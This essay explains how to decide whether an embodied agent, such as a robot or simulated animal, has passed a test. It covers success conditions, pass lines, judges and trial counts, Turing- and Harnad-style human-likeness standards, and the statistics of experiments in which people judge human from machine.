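# Deciding when an embodied agent has passed a test

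## What is being tested, and what a verdict requires

An embodied agent is a system that senses and acts in a physical or simulated space, where its actions change what it senses next. Examples include household robots, self-driving cars and computer-controlled characters that navigate simulated buildings. Engineers test these agents to compare designs, and buyers and regulators want to know whether a machine is fit to use. Some philosophers and scientists have proposed physical tests as evidence of intelligence. In each case, somebody has to decide whether the agent passed, based on events that lasted minutes or hours, and the events alone are seldom enough to determine the verdict.

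The Turing test, the most famous test of a machine, tests conversation and is much easier to mark than a physical test. It is a useful starting point because a physical test has to recreate several of its parts or do without them.

### The dialogue test as a procedure

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and must decide which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong identification, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Answers are typed so that the players' voices don't identify them. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before.

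Turing designed the imitation game to exclude bodies because he wanted "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities" of a person. A witness may boast of strength or beauty, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations".

Turing left parts of the procedure open. The figures of five minutes and 70 per cent come from his prediction that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that the percentage, the duration and the number of exchanges can all be adjusted. Turing suggested using several interrogators and compiling statistics, but did not say how many trials would be enough.

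Anyone who runs the test has to fill those gaps. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) gave each interrogator five minutes to chat with a person and a program at once on a split screen, then asked for a single verdict on which was human. They analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5, a language model instructed to adopt a particular persona, as the human in 73 per cent of its games. They picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23 per cent, so they could at least tell a weak machine from a person. Jones and Bergen also published the transcripts, so a reader who doubts a verdict can read the same conversations the interrogator judged.

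### What changes when the agent has a body

In robotics, a policy is the program, usually a trained network, that turns what the agent senses into actions. In *CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot's policy took in camera images and an instruction, put out movements for the next 1.6 seconds, then repeated this with new images. A trial, also called an episode or a rollout, is one run of a task from a set starting state to a stopping point. Chen and colleagues ran 100 trials per task to measure each version of their policy.

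Teleoperation means that a person controls the machine remotely. In the same project, an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset, with a controller in each hand and a tracker on each ankle, controlled the robot for two hours on each task to record training data for the policy. An intervention is any human help during a run, such as a reset, a correction or a takeover.

A robot trial leaves no transcript of what happened. The robot's log records the commands its policy issued, but it may be hard to tell from these where, say, a cup ended up. Video is the usual substitute, but a poor one. In *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), a paper on a model that judges robot videos, one person tried to label 200 clips from public collections as successes or failures and could not decide on 65 of them.

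Even with a perfect recording, someone would still have to divide a continuous movement into "not done" and "done". Turing noted that "everything really moves continuously" and that treating a light switch as definitely on or off is a convenient fiction. This fiction causes no trouble for typed text, since nobody argues over whether a letter is an E, but it can for positions in space. *SPECOLA* (2026), which describes a tool for evaluating robots, gives an example from a simulated task in which a robot puts a pudding into a basket. The benchmark's rule passed one run by 0.056 millimetres and failed another by 14.9 millimetres, although the two runs differed by less than the width of the pudding.

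Testers also cannot repeat the start of a physical trial exactly. An interrogator can put exactly the same question to a second machine, but a plate put back on the table ends up slightly to the left, and the sunlight has changed. Turing noted that very small errors in the starting conditions of a physical system can have an overwhelming effect later, and that digital computers are useful partly because they avoid this. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) saw how large the effect can be. Their shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four starting arrangements. After a reorganisation of the laboratory, they matched the same four arrangements again, and the policy failed in all eight trials.

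A robot's mistakes can also do lasting damage. An interrogator who gets a silly answer can ask something else, but a robot that breaks a plate cannot undo it. *Physical AI*, a survey of the field (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), notes that a failure may leave the robot unable to continue its original plan. A ten-minute chore is therefore unlike an exam with ten separate questions, because a mistake in the second minute can change the task for the remaining eight.

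A robot can also fail after it appears to have succeeded. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* describes a robot that poured ice from a cup into a sink, then moved the cup around above the table for a few seconds, put it down and tipped it over. Of three of the paper's researchers who watched, two called the run a failure and one called it a success. *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of disagreement between its scores and those of other evaluators, some of whom had credited a robot for lifting an object that it later dropped.

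Most embodied tests also change the judge's role. In Turing's game, the experimenter counts how often the interrogator is mistaken. Some embodied tests keep that standard, as Stevan Harnad's and Anthony Zador's proposals do by requiring behaviour like a human's or an animal's. Most instead check whether the agent completed a task, so a judge's mistake makes the result wrong. The judge may pass an agent that does not meet the standard (a false pass) or fail one that does (a false fail).

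### A table to clear

Suppose a home robot must move three plates, a bowl, a glass and a cup from a table into a dishwasher within ten minutes without breaking anything.

In one trial, the robot loads the plates, the bowl and the glass into the dishwasher, and they stay where it puts them. One plate catches on the edge of the rack, and a person nudges it free with a finger. The robot places the cup last, upside down on the upper rack. As the arm withdraws, the cup topples onto its side but stays inside the machine, unbroken. The robot stops at nine minutes and twenty seconds.

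A robot was told to clear a table into the dishwasher, and a person nudged a plate free when the robot got stuck. One evaluator passes the run because the table is empty, all six items are inside, nothing broke, and the robot finished with time to spare. This evaluator discounts the nudge because it moved the plate by only a centimetre. A second evaluator fails the run, counting only five items as loaded because one cup is on its side and will come out dirty. This evaluator also objects that nobody knows how the trial would have gone without the person's help.

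Both readings are reasonable, and runs this untidy are common. Navasardyan and colleagues collected about 2,300 recordings of real robots handling objects. Of the runs that met their goal, 38.9 per cent included a harmful event (such as a collision or a spill), a repeated attempt at a step, or both.

### Five decisions

The two evaluators saw the same events. They disagree because the instruction left several choices open, and changing just one can reverse the verdict.

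A verdict most obviously requires a success condition, the rule that defines which states or histories of the world count as having done the task. This run satisfies "every item is inside the dishwasher" but, at the end, not "every item sits where the water can clean it". The second condition was briefly true after the robot let go of the cup and before the cup fell, so the rule must also specify when to check. *UMI-Bench 1.0* (2026), a set of tabletop tasks for real robots, gives full credit only if the final physical state is stable. The ban on breakage applies to the whole history, since a robot could smash a glass and still leave a tidy rack.

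A verdict also requires a pass line, which is the score, success rate or failure rate at which the agent passes. Under the stricter rule about the cup, the robot has done five sixths of the job, a progress score of about 0.83, so it would pass if the line were 0.8 but not if it were 1. *π0.7* (2026), which presents a general-purpose robot model, scores the task of setting a table out of 7. Someone has to choose a passing score before such a result can give a verdict.

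Someone or something must also judge the result. A person beside the dishwasher sees the cup fall, while a camera pointed at the table shows only that the table is now empty. The judge's interests also matter, because whoever built the robot knows what it was meant to do and may see that instead of what it did. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the behaviour's designer write the success criteria and another person apply them, partly because someone new to the task will notice vague wording.

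A verdict requires enough trials as well as accurate judgment of each one. A robot that succeeds half the time will pass a one-trial test half the time, however careful the judge. The number of trials used in practice is partly a matter of convention. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of work on robot hands, reports that one research team uses 50 trials per task, policy and condition on real hardware and 200 in simulation, and remarks that the team set these numbers "by fiat rather than derivation".

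The last question is whether the agent itself produced the behaviour the judge saw. The nudge raises this question in a mild form, but a person at remote controls, or a fixed sequence of movements that ignored the cameras, could have filled the same rack. One way to handle small interventions is to record them separately. In the experiments in *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), the session clock stopped whenever a person helped the robot, and the researchers logged the human time separately. In its monograph, also called *Physical AI* (2026), the Shanghai AI Laboratory likewise recommends that evaluators distinguish autonomous from assisted completion.

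Sometimes a test records a success that the agent did nothing to cause. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) describes a simulated benchmark in which 5 of 200 scenarios registered a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had meaningfully acted. Without a rule to exclude these scenarios, a policy that did nothing would have had a success rate of 2.5 per cent.

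Two versions of the rule about the cup, two pass lines (0.8 and 1) and two policies on help (allow one nudge, or disqualify the run) give eight ways of marking the trial. The trial passes under three of them. If the nudge is allowed, it passes under the lenient rule at either line and under the strict rule at 0.8. An evaluator who chooses among the eight after watching the robot can get whichever verdict they prefer, which is a good reason to write the choices down beforehand.

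### What "passed" may claim

"Passed" can refer to claims that vary widely in scope. The narrowest is that a particular run succeeded. An evaluator can establish this without statistics by examining the run closely, given a success condition, a pass line, a competent judge and some assurance about who or what did the work.

Calling an agent reliable makes a claim about trials nobody has run yet. The claim needs a success rate and the conditions under which that rate holds, such as this table, this kitchen, these six items and no help. The shirt-folding policy that went from 13 successes in 20 to none in 8 shows how much the result can depend on the conditions. It can also depend on how successes are counted. Gao and colleagues observe that a 90 per cent success rate with retries is not the same as 90 per cent at the first attempt, a difference that matters to a household that has to stand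 by for the second attempt.

A reliability claim also needs a definition of "the agent". The *Physical AI* monograph from Shanghai distinguishes tests of a model, tests of the whole system with its sensors, body and protective controls, and tests of an application, which include the human effort that keeps the service going. If the builder of the table-clearing robot fits a new gripper, the old trials still provide some evidence about the policy but much less about the whole robot.

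The largest claim is that the agent has a general ability, such as competence at housework or even intelligence. Clearing tables any number of times can't establish this, because every trial samples the same task. Wai-keung Fung makes a similar point about athletics in Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026). At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58, but on a predictable track with a fixed finish line. Fung would rather know whether a robot can handle an unfamiliar object, recover from its own mistakes, and work for long periods without human help.

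An agent that can do a task may fail at the same task when only its means of acting changes. *ROSWORLD* (2026) tested five AI models on 40 computer tasks each. Working directly on the computer, the models completed 185 of the 200. When they had to deliver their inputs through a robot, they completed 49 with a single-arm probe and 47 with a pair of robot hands. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 39 of its 40 tasks on screen and 3 with the hands.

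## Indistinguishability from a human or an animal as the standard

An evaluator can use a human or an animal as the standard instead of writing a success condition for every task. An agent passes a human-likeness test if judges cannot tell its behaviour from a human's, and some researchers have proposed similar tests based on animals. The evaluator then does not have to define good housework or good dam building, because people and beavers already provide examples. They still have to decide which behaviour to compare, for how long, and how close a match to require.

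### Harnad's Total Turing Test

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad extended Turing's test to the whole range of human behaviour. *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (Harnad, 1991) starts from the philosophical problem of other minds. You know that you have experiences, but you cannot check whether anyone else does. We credit other people with minds because they behave much as we do. Harnad argued that if behaviour is our only basis for this judgment, we have no grounds for denying a mind to a robot that behaves indistinguishably from a person.

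Harnad's next premise is that people do much more than converse; they also recognise, handle and describe real objects. Harnad agreed with Turing that a machine's looks should not count, but typed messages also hide whether it can pick up a cup. The Total Turing Test therefore requires a candidate to do everything real people can do, among real objects and people, in a way that people cannot distinguish from how humans do it.

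Harnad asked for the full range of human ability because many different mechanisms can reproduce a fragment of it. He compared a model of one skill to a law of motion that covers only some objects in some situations. Countless wrong laws would fit so few observations, but each further observation rules some of them out. By the same reasoning, we learn very little about minds from a robot that can only clear tables, however well it does it.

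Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, ranked tests by how closely a system must match a human. The lowest level, t1, covers "toy" systems that do one thing, such as play chess. T2 is typed conversation, and T3, the Total Turing Test, adds everything a body does in the world. T4 also requires the same internal workings, down to the neurons, and T5 requires the same physical material. To argue for stopping at T3, Harnad imagined you learning that nine friends you have known for forty years are all artificial. Three match humans only in behaviour, three also match in their internal workings, and three match in every physical respect. Harnad asked which of them could safely lose their civil rights, and expected readers to answer "none".

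Harnad also drew on the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for answering Chinese messages. The replies pass a typed test, but the person doesn't understand them, so Searle concluded that following such rules cannot be enough for understanding. Harnad argued that the thought experiment doesn't work against a robot that sees. A person who receives only the output of the robot's cameras is not doing everything the robot does, and a person who looks at the scene in place of the cameras does see it.

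### Why a majority of judges is not enough

Turing dismissed the idea of settling by opinion poll whether machines can think. In *The Annotation Game* (2008), a line-by-line commentary on Turing's paper, Harnad complained that Turing then brought the poll back by predicting how often an average interrogator would be right after five minutes. Harnad had no doubt that programs could already do well by this measure, but called the result a "meaningless" demographic fact. In his view, cognitive science tries to find a mechanism that really has human abilities, and an experiment doesn't succeed by fooling most of the experimenters most of the time. He required the candidate to be indistinguishable from a human to everyone, for a lifetime if need be. By this standard, GPT-4.5's 73 per cent would not count towards a pass.

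A vote also mixes up two criteria that Harnad wanted to keep apart: whether the candidate can do what people can do, and whether anything about how it does so reveals that it is a machine. A robot that cannot tie a shoelace fails the first criterion, while one that ties it perfectly, but with a movement no human wrist could make, fails the second.

Harnad's alternative also has a problem, because judges sometimes mistake people for machines. Whenever Jones and Bergen's interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human, they judged a real person to be the machine. A rule that failed every candidate whom anyone ever took for a machine would therefore fail people too. "Indistinguishable to everyone" has to mean that no judge can reliably tell the difference, and testing a judge's reliability requires counting right and wrong answers.

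### A test that never ends

A robot can fail a lifetime test at any time but can never conclusively pass it, because it may still give itself away later. Suppose a robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of exposing itself. It would go undetected for a year about 96 per cent of the time, but for forty years only about 23 per cent of the time. An evaluator who stopped after a year would usually pass a robot that would probably be found out eventually. Testing it for a whole human lifespan would show only how it behaved with the people it happened to meet, and the result would come decades too late for a buyer.

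Harnad requires a robot to have the capacity to behave like a person for a lifetime. A shorter test can support the claim that it has this capacity, just as an experiment can support a theory that later data might overturn. In a 1989 paper quoted by his critic Larry Hauser, Harnad accepted that any pass is "only provisional". A provisional pass is good enough for a long scientific project, but an evaluator who needs a verdict still has to decide when to stop testing, and Harnad gives no rule for that.

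In *Robots Aren't as Smart as You Think* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), the roboticist Angelica Lim suggested a much shorter period. She proposed using the same times for robots as the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition, which had rounds of five minutes, 25 minutes and so on. A robot labelled "Turing 25" could run for up to 25 minutes without being revealed as non-human. To earn the label, it would need natural gaze, blinking, gestures and tone of voice, all timed to fit together.

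Lim did not want robots to deceive people. At a café in Osaka, an android had greeted her and taken her order while, as she knew, a person upstairs controlled it. Her proposal would require any robot that a person operates at all times to be labelled as such. The "Turing 25" label would warn people how convincing an autonomous robot can be.

The label specifies a duration but not how many people must meet the robot or what they may ask it to do. Suppose ten visitors each talk to the same robot. The quickest recognizes it as a robot after four minutes, and half have done so by minute 25. The robot is "Turing 4" if one discovery is enough and "Turing 25" if the label describes how long a typical visitor takes.

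### Hauser's objections

The philosopher Larry Hauser thought Harnad's argument undermined itself. Harnad held that there is "no evidence" that anyone else has a mind, because any behaviour could occur without one. In *Reaping the Whirlwind*, Hauser (1993) asked how a harder behavioural test could then be an improvement. If passing either a typed test or a robot test is no evidence of a mind, the robot test cannot provide better evidence than the typed one.

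Harnad replied that the robot test is a better guide for anyone trying to reproduce human abilities, because it covers more of them. A robot is also easier to catch out than a pen-pal, since it has more behaviour to examine. He added that we can never have positive evidence of consciousness in others, but a failure to match human behaviour could count as negative evidence.

In making this last point, Harnad concedes more than he seems to have intended. If failing a test makes it less likely that a candidate has a mind, passing must make it more likely, because the probability before the test is a weighted average of the probabilities after a pass and after a fail. Suppose you give a candidate a 50 per cent chance of having a mind and a 50 per cent chance of passing. If a fail would lower your estimate that it has a mind to 30 per cent, a pass has to raise it to 70. So Hauser is right that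 passing a useful test of minds must provide some evidence of a mind. Harnad can still say that this evidence is never conclusive, and Harnad (2011) denied that passing T3 entails understanding by definition.

Hauser also criticized Harnad's conjecture that language depends on bodily abilities. Harnad had compared learning language from words alone to learning it from a dictionary, where each definition leads only to more words. He held that at least some words must get their meaning from direct contact with things. Hauser argued that if the conjecture is true, any machine that passes the typed test must already have the bodily abilities, so the robot test is unnecessary. If it is false, a machine might understand language without a body, and the robot test would wrongly fail it.

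Harnad argued that if language depends on bodily abilities, anyone who builds a machine that can converse will have to build those abilities too, and should test them directly. If a program could pass the typed test without them, he thought Searle's argument would show that it had no mind. Language models without bodies have since passed a five-minute version of the typed test, so the second case now matters more than it did when Harnad wrote.

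Hauser held that Searle's argument counts against a robot as much as against a program that passes the typed test. People with blindsight respond to things in front of them without consciously seeing them. Searle could stand in for the robot's cameras in the same way, turning light into signals without any conscious sight. Harnad replied that Searle can take the place of a program only because a program is the same whatever runs it, which is not true of a body.

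Hauser's most practical objection is that everyday judgments demand far less than the Total Turing Test. People say a dog wants to go out without checking whether it can converse. The full test would exclude every animal and might also exclude people who are blind, deaf or paralysed. Harnad had argued in 1991 that researchers should model the normal case first, and added in 2008 that only abilities common to people in general matter. Hauser doubted that there is a normal case, since no individual can do most of what people can do.

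This objection matters even to an evaluator who isn't asking whether the robot has a mind. Nobody can list everything people can do, let alone test a robot on all of it. Failure at one task, such as comforting a child, is also little evidence of whether the robot can clear a table.

### Testing a body through a keyboard

The cognitive scientist Robert French had a different reason for thinking the robot test unnecessary. He thought a careful interrogator could investigate a machine's body by typing. In *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) recommended "subcognitive" questions, which draw on associations that people build up over a lifetime, mostly without noticing. One set asks the candidate to rate smells from 1 to 10, including fried garlic, a wet bath towel and a hospital corridor. Another asks how well the invented name "Flugly" would suit a glamorous actress or a child's teddy bear.

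French gave an unusually exact procedure for marking the answers. Before the test, the interrogator asks the questions of a large random sample of people from the same population as the human contestant and records the distribution of their answers. She then asks both contestants the same questions and judges the human to be the one whose answers are statistically closer to the sample's.

Other questions are small experiments on the body. French asks the candidate to press both hands together, fold down the middle fingers so that their knuckles touch, and then try to move the other fingers apart one pair at a time. A human can't separate the ring fingers. In another experiment, the candidate touches their nose to a mark on the screen, so the interrogator knows where each eye's blind spot falls. Letters then flash around the screen, and a human will miss any that land in a blind spot.

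French concluded that no machine could pass a rigorous typed test unless it had a human body and had lived a human life. That made the test useless as a measure of general intelligence, and he saw no point in making it harder. He compared Harnad to a committee that certifies people as strong if they can lift a 5,000-pound rock, and then responds to worries about trickery by raising the weight to 25 tonnes. Nobody could lift the first rock. (French also wrote that a machine that looked different from the human would fail Harnad's test at once, although Harnad had excluded appearance.)

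GPT-4.5's success is evidence against French's forecast, but it isn't decisive, because Jones and Bergen's interrogators had only five minutes and no prepared profile of human answers. French's reasoning also has a gap, because he assumed that a machine would need either to have had the relevant experiences or to have been given each answer by a programmer. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, including descriptions of smells and sensations. French's paper gives the solution to the finger puzzle, so a model trained on that paper could repeat it without having hands. The blind-spot experiment is harder to pass by learning from text, although French allowed that a machine might calculate which letters a human would miss.

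Harnad cited French's earlier work in support of the robot test. They agreed that talk about the world draws on bodily experience, but disagreed about whether a typed conversation is enough to test for that experience. For robots, the results from *ROSWORLD* favour testing the body directly, because the models did far worse with robot hands than on screen, and a typed conversation would not have shown the size of that gap.

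### An artificial beaver

Harnad allowed that each species could have its own series of tests, but thought testing should end with humans, because we are less sure that a creature has a mind when it is less like us. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023), in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, proposed starting with animals, for engineering reasons. Animals have been evolving ways to move, sense and handle things for more than 500 million years, whereas abstract thought is recent and depends on those older abilities. If a machine could match a mouse, they argued, the remaining step to human intelligence would be much smaller.

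Zador and colleagues propose an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of its living counterpart. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. They imagine a series of increasingly difficult tests based on worms, flies, fish, rodents and primates, the animals that neuroscientists know best. The benchmark for each species would be recordings of real animals, including measurements of their movements from three-dimensional video.

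Zador and colleagues call several earlier proposals similar to theirs, including Ortiz's 2016 article *Why We Need a Physically Embodied Turing Test and What It Might Look Like*. Unlike Harnad, they accept a simulated animal as a candidate, because simulation allows large-scale research, and they expect successful virtual animals to be adapted to real robots later. Harnad ruled out simulated candidates, arguing that a simulated aeroplane does not fly. He wrote that a test in virtual reality would only fool the judge's senses.

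Zador and colleagues name a standard but don't say how long a test should last, who should judge it, or how close a match must be to pass. They leave the details for each species to the groups that will use the tests, and hope funders and competitions will encourage common rules.

Anyone running the beaver test today would have to make these decisions themselves. The test could last an hour or a whole season. A biologist could judge it by eye, or a program could compare the artificial beaver's movements with the recordings. The comparison might cover the finished dam, the order in which the beaver placed the branches, or the path of each paw. No two real beavers build exactly alike, so the evaluator would also have to decide how much difference to allow.

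### Variation between animals as the yardstick

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) argue in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that a good computer model of a brain should differ from real brains no more than real brains differ from one another. The same method also works for deciding how much difference to allow in behaviour.

The evaluator chooses a measure of how different two individuals are, then applies it to every pair of real animals and to every pairing of the model with a real animal. With five real beavers, this gives ten distances between real beavers and five between the artificial beaver and a real one. If real beavers typically differ by 0.3, an artificial beaver that differs from them by about 0.3 is within the normal range, while one that differs by 0.6 probably is not. The evaluator then uses a statistical test to check whether the two sets of distances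 could have come from the same distribution. The model passes if the test finds no significant difference and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

Feather and colleagues apply this standard to internal activity as well as behaviour, because systems that work very differently inside can behave identically. Ned Block's imagined machine, which looks up every reply in a stored table, is an extreme example. Their test therefore goes beyond T3 towards Harnad's T4, which he expected to be unnecessary.

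No model of a whole brain passes yet. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* reports that models of some single regions are close. In a part of the macaque brain that helps to recognise objects, models predict an animal's activity about 90 per cent as well as another animal's activity does. In a region of the primate frontal cortex, they fall far short.

A model can also pass because the evaluator collected too little data. With only three animals, there are three distances between animals and three between the model and an animal. The rank-sum test, one of the tests Feather and colleagues suggest, then cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.1, so at the usual threshold of 0.05 it will never find a significant difference, however much the model differs from the animals. To reject a bad model, the evaluator would have to rely on the requirement that the model's distances not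 be systematically larger, and Feather and colleagues leave the choice of statistic for that requirement to the user. They acknowledge that a pass may only show that the data were too weak to reject the model, and they recommend repeating the test with new datasets and measures.

An agent can also fail a standard based on likeness by being too good. Feather and colleagues note that researchers don't generally consider a model brain-like if its performance is superhuman, because the model is then easy to tell from a person. The sprinting robot in Beijing, for example, would fail a human-likeness test on speed alone.

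### Judging only the finished house

In a talk published as Sequoia Capital's *The Physical Turing Test* (2025), Jim Fan, who directs AI research on robots at the chip company NVIDIA, proposed a test based only on the result of a task. As Radical Ventures' *Jim Fan on The Future of Robotics and Embodied AI* describes it, you hold a large party that leaves your home in a mess, then go to work. You return to a clean house and a cooked dinner, and nothing shows whether a person or a robot did the work. Humanoid Guide's *Jim Fan in Three Minutes* quotes a shorter version from 2026, in which "you cannot tell whether a human or a robot did the task."

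Fan's test specifies some details that Zador and colleagues leave open. The householder is the judge, and the robot has until the householder comes home. The judge never sees the robot, so its appearance does not count, as Harnad wanted. A robot with wheels and three arms could pass, and so could one that cleaned the kitchen at ten times human speed. A judge who watched either robot work, or compared its movements with recordings of people, would immediately recognize it as a robot.

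The human standard can pass a run that a written success condition would fail. In the earlier dishwasher example, five items are in place and a cup is lying on its side. The strict rule fails that run, but people also leave cups on their sides, so a householder who opened the dishwasher could not tell from the cup that a robot had loaded it.

The householder would also never learn that someone had nudged a plate free, or that the robot had dropped a glass and swept up the pieces. A robot that a person had steered from another room all day would leave the same clean house as one that had worked alone. Watching the robot might not reveal whether a person was steering it either, since a customer in the Osaka café could see the android but not the person upstairs.

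## Experiments in which people judge human from machine

Researchers have run small human-likeness tests on robots and simulated characters. Judges talk to a robot, play a game beside one or watch recordings of its movements, then say whether a person or a program was controlling it. Whether the machine passes often depends on the pass rule the experimenters chose and on how human the real people seemed under the same conditions.

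### Three pass rules

Experimenters use three rules to decide whether a machine has passed, and sometimes mix them up. Under a majority rule, the machine passes if judges call it human more than half the time. Under a chance rule, it passes if judges tell humans from machines no better than by guessing. Under a parity rule, it passes if judges call it human as often as they call real humans human.

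The same result can count as a pass under one rule and a failure under another. *React to This (RTT)* (Zhang, Etesam and Lim, 2025) cites an experiment by Jones and Bergen that used five-minute typed conversations. Judges took the language model GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time, and real people 67 per cent of the time. GPT-4 passes if a machine must be taken for a human more than half the time, but fails if it must be taken for a human as often as real people are.

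*Human or Machine?* (2026), which tests systems that converse by voice, treats a score above 50 per cent as a sign that judges cannot distinguish the machine from a person. But if judges call a machine human 60 per cent of the time and real people human 95 per cent of the time, they can tell the difference fairly well, even though the machine scores above 50 per cent.

When judges meet equal numbers of humans and machines, one at a time, the chance and parity rules are closely linked. Overall accuracy is then the average of the shares of humans and machines that judges identify correctly, so it is exactly 50 per cent when judges label both groups human at the same rate. This does not always hold when the numbers are unequal. A judge who meets nine machines and one human, and labels all ten as machines, is right 90 per cent of the time without being able to tell them apart.

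Some experimenters present a human and a machine together and ask which is which. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) describes a version with written answers, in which some judges had to pick the human and others the AI. Because exactly one of the two is a machine, a judge who suspects machines everywhere can't label both as machines. A machine that seems as human as the person would be picked as the human half the time, so a majority rule requires it to seem more human than the person. GPT-4.5 met that requirement, as it was taken for the human 73 per cent of the time. Its judges were therefore right only 27 per cent of the time, much worse than guessing, so they could evidently tell the two apart but had the wrong idea of which was the human.

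### A robot run by a person or a program

In *AI or Human?*, Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025) tested 34 people with a two-armed robot called IVO in a Barcelona laboratory. Each person asked IVO questions as if it were a university concierge, and decided whether to hand it a small package. They did both tasks twice, once with the robot standing still and once with it moving around. A hidden human operator typed the robot's replies for 17 of the people, and the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote them for the other 17. After each of their four interactions, participants judged whether they were dealing with a human or a machine, for 136 judgements in total.

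| Who was in control | Judged human | Judged AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human operator | 18 | 50 | 68 |
| AI | 15 | 53 | 68 |

The AI fails under the majority rule, since judges called it human only 22 per cent of the time. It passes under the chance rule, because 71 of the 136 judgements (52 per cent) were correct. It also comes close to parity with the human operators, who would have failed the majority rule too, since judges called them human only 26 per cent of the time.

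Signal detection theory separates how well judges can tell two sources apart (sensitivity) from how far they lean towards one answer (bias). A single accuracy figure mixes the two. The theory assumes that each interaction leaves the judge with an impression of how human the robot seemed. These impressions vary between interactions and form a bell curve for each type of operator, and the two curves have the same spread. The judge answers "human" whenever the impression is above some threshold.

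Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Bias, written c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them. If H is the share of human operators judged human and F is the share of AI operators judged human, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. In Hriscu and colleagues' experiment, H is 18/68, or 0.265, and F is 15/68, or 0.221. Their z values are −0.63 and −0.77, so d′ is 0.14 and c is 0.70.

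A d′ of 0 would mean that judges could not tell the operators apart. An unbiased judge would be right 69 per cent of the time with a d′ of 1, but only 53 per cent of the time with a d′ of 0.14. The bias is much larger. A positive c means that judges leaned towards "AI", and here an interaction had to seem 0.7 standard deviations more human than the midpoint before they answered "human". These figures describe the whole group because each participant met only one type of operator, so individual sensitivity cannot be calculated.

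The experiment itself may have caused much of this bias. Both operators spoke through the same synthetic voice. The human operators had to type their answers and base them only on a document about a fictional building. To match their typing speed, Hriscu and colleagues delayed the AI's replies by one second plus about 0.3 seconds per character, or 13 seconds for 40 characters. Participants mentioned slow responses 70 times to explain a verdict of "AI" and 20 times to explain a verdict of "human". Hriscu and colleagues also suggest that operators who followed their instructions strictly sometimes came across as machines. So the two scores may be close partly because the set-up made the people seem less human.

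The robot's movements could not help people tell human from AI, because the same software moved IVO in both conditions and the operator only triggered it. The experiment therefore tested a conversation held through a robot, and provides very little evidence about whether people can recognize when a human is controlling a body. *Can People Distinguish Human and AI Agency in Humanoid Teleoperation?* (2026) describes a design better suited to that question. The AI generated the robot's facial expressions and gestures as well as its speech, and 50 online participants rated eight clips on a scale from −10 (AI) to 10 (human). The robot, its face and its voice were the same whether a human or the AI was in control.

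### No difference found is not the same as no difference

Hriscu and colleagues used a binomial test to calculate how often guessing would produce a result at least this good. The probability was 0.334, so guessing would get 71 or more of the 136 judgements right about a third of the time. This gives no reason to think that the judges could tell the operators apart, but it doesn't show that they couldn't. Even if all the judgements were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for accuracy would run from about 44 to 61 per cent.

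The judgements were not independent, because each person judged the same operator four times. Someone who decided in the first interaction that IVO was an AI would probably say so again in the second. In the extreme case, if each person's four answers carried no more information than one, the experiment would amount to 34 judgements and the interval would widen to roughly 35 to 69 per cent.

To show that two rates are equal for practical purposes, an experimenter must choose the largest acceptable difference in advance, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) includes such a tolerance, written ε, in its formal definition of one agent passing for another. Suppose Hriscu and colleagues had set a tolerance of 10 percentage points for the gap between the human and AI operators. They observed a gap of 4 points, but its interval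 runs from about −10 to 19 even if every judgement is independent, so they would need more participants before they could claim parity.

In the question-and-answer task, human operators averaged 10 exchanges with the robot moving and almost 12 with it standing still, while the AI averaged fewer than six in both conditions. Judges might have noticed this difference if they had met both the human and AI operators, but each met only one.

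### What real people score

Angelica Lim, who suggested the "Turing 25" label, worked with Zhang and Etesam on a much shorter test for non-verbal behaviour. A judge interacts with a character for one minute without speaking, then says whether a person is controlling it. The character passes if most judges think a person is.

In the first trial, 20 adults stood in front of a large television and spent a minute with each of six animated characters, including a human, a penguin, a banana and a toilet. A hidden operator controlled all six through software that copied the operator's facial expressions and upper-body movements. Zhang and colleagues had told participants that the characters were autonomous and asked them to find out what each could do. Participants pulled faces, threw pretend punches and tried to peel the banana. In interviews afterwards, only 8 of the 20 said they had suspected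 that a person controlled any of the characters.

Four participants suspected an operator behind the human character, the most for any character. Nobody suspected one behind the banana or the toilet. All six characters would therefore have failed under the majority rule, although a person had produced every reaction.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a fair trial of the rule, because participants had been given the wrong answer beforehand. The participants' explanations suggest other problems. Some took quick reactions as a sign of a person, but one took them as a sign of a program. Another thought the characters' reaction times were too uniform, and three had expected more from a human-controlled character. Network delays also slowed some of the operator's reactions.

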